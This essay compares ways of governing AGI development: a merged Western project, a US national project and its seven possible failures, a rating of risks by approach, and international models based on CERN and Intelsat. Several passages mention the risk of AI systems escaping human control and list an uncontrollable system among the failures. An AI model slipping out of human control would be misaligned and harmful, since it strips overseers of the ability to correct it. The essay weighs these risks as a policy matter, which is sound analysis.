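Forethought concludes that the overall effect of merging Western AGI development is "very unclear", but its best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It accepts that it could be wrong if only a single project could protect its models, if regulation of several companies failed, or if China could not speed up in response. The judgement also depends on the estimated risk of AI escaping human control, which Forethought puts below 10%, lower than many in the field do. Someone who thinks the risk is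 much higher could accept the same arguments and still prefer one project, if they expected it to be more careful.

Forethought also thinks that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. This seems right, and it weakens one common argument for a government-run project, which is that officials are too slow or too ill-informed to regulate several companies. Such officials would probably also struggle to run a project.

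### Seven ways a national project could fail

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* takes a much darker view of both options. It describes a US national project that races to build superintelligence, perhaps to gain a decisive military advantage and control AI development elsewhere. It calls this project "unlikely to succeed at its stated goals" and lists seven ways it could fail, in rough order of time:

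1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or hostile states obtain dangerous capabilities.
3. The project provokes sabotage or war.
4. Progress stalls because the project lacks compute or current methods reach their limit.
5. The project builds a system that people cannot control.
6. Superintelligence does not give a decisive advantage, for example because nuclear deterrence still works.
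7. Someone uses the AI to seize power, or the government cannot agree to use it at all.

Any one of these seven dangers would defeat the project. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each, and the chances were independent, it would have a 21% chance of avoiding them all. But the chances are not independent, since a large lead over China would make several of the dangers less likely, and the same calculation would make almost any ambitious plan look hopeless. A project with smaller aims, such as building AGI for scientific use, also would not need a decisive military advantage.

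The institute also rates the main risks of each approach.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lasting regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Several companies, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the institute's judgement, which starts from the belief that superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. It rates a national project better than several companies only on misuse, because fewer people could obtain the project's models. The one other benefit it sees in centralisation is that a later halt would be easier to arrange with fewer developers. The institute would prefer governments to build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use them.

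### International projects

An international project might avoid giving one government control of AGI. The best-known model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in the 1950s. Its member states share the costs, and each has one vote. The laboratory does no military work and publishes its results.

A "CERN for AI" could reassure countries that fear American dominance. On its own, though, it would be one more competitor, and an underfunded one if its budget were similar to CERN's, a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore combines such a project with a worldwide moratorium, in which one secure, closely monitored laboratory could slowly develop advanced AI while everyone else stopped. This would remove most of the pressure to hurry, as long as governments could enforce the moratorium. It would not settle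 who controls the finished system, and the laboratory would have to give up CERN's openness, since publishing the weights would spread the technology it was meant to contain.

A joint venture modelled on Intelsat would be easier to negotiate. The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. Each member's share depended mainly on how much it used the system. The American member, Comsat, began with about 61% and managed the network. A similar AGI venture could let Washington lead while allies contributed money, researchers and chip-making technology in return for votes and access. The allies' votes would be some check on an American president. Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited each member to 40% of the board's votes.

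The Intelsat model does not solve the problem of China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and started a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks posed little danger, but two blocs racing to superintelligence would have the same reasons to cut corners as two countries.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more favourable to an international project than Forethought's earlier note was to a Western one. It tentatively says such a project is feasible and desirable, and includes a draft treaty, but warns that the details are almost certainly wrong. The two notes are compatible because foreign partners could limit one government's power in a way that a purely American project's own rules could not.

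CERN and Intelsat show that governments can share an expensive technology, but neither dealt with one that might decide a war. Britain helped build the atomic bomb and expected to keep sharing the results, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of that cooperation. The same year, the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Partners in an AGI project on American soil would need a stronger position than the British had. They could, for example, control machines the project could not replace or hold their own copies of the model weights, although each extra copy would make theft easier.
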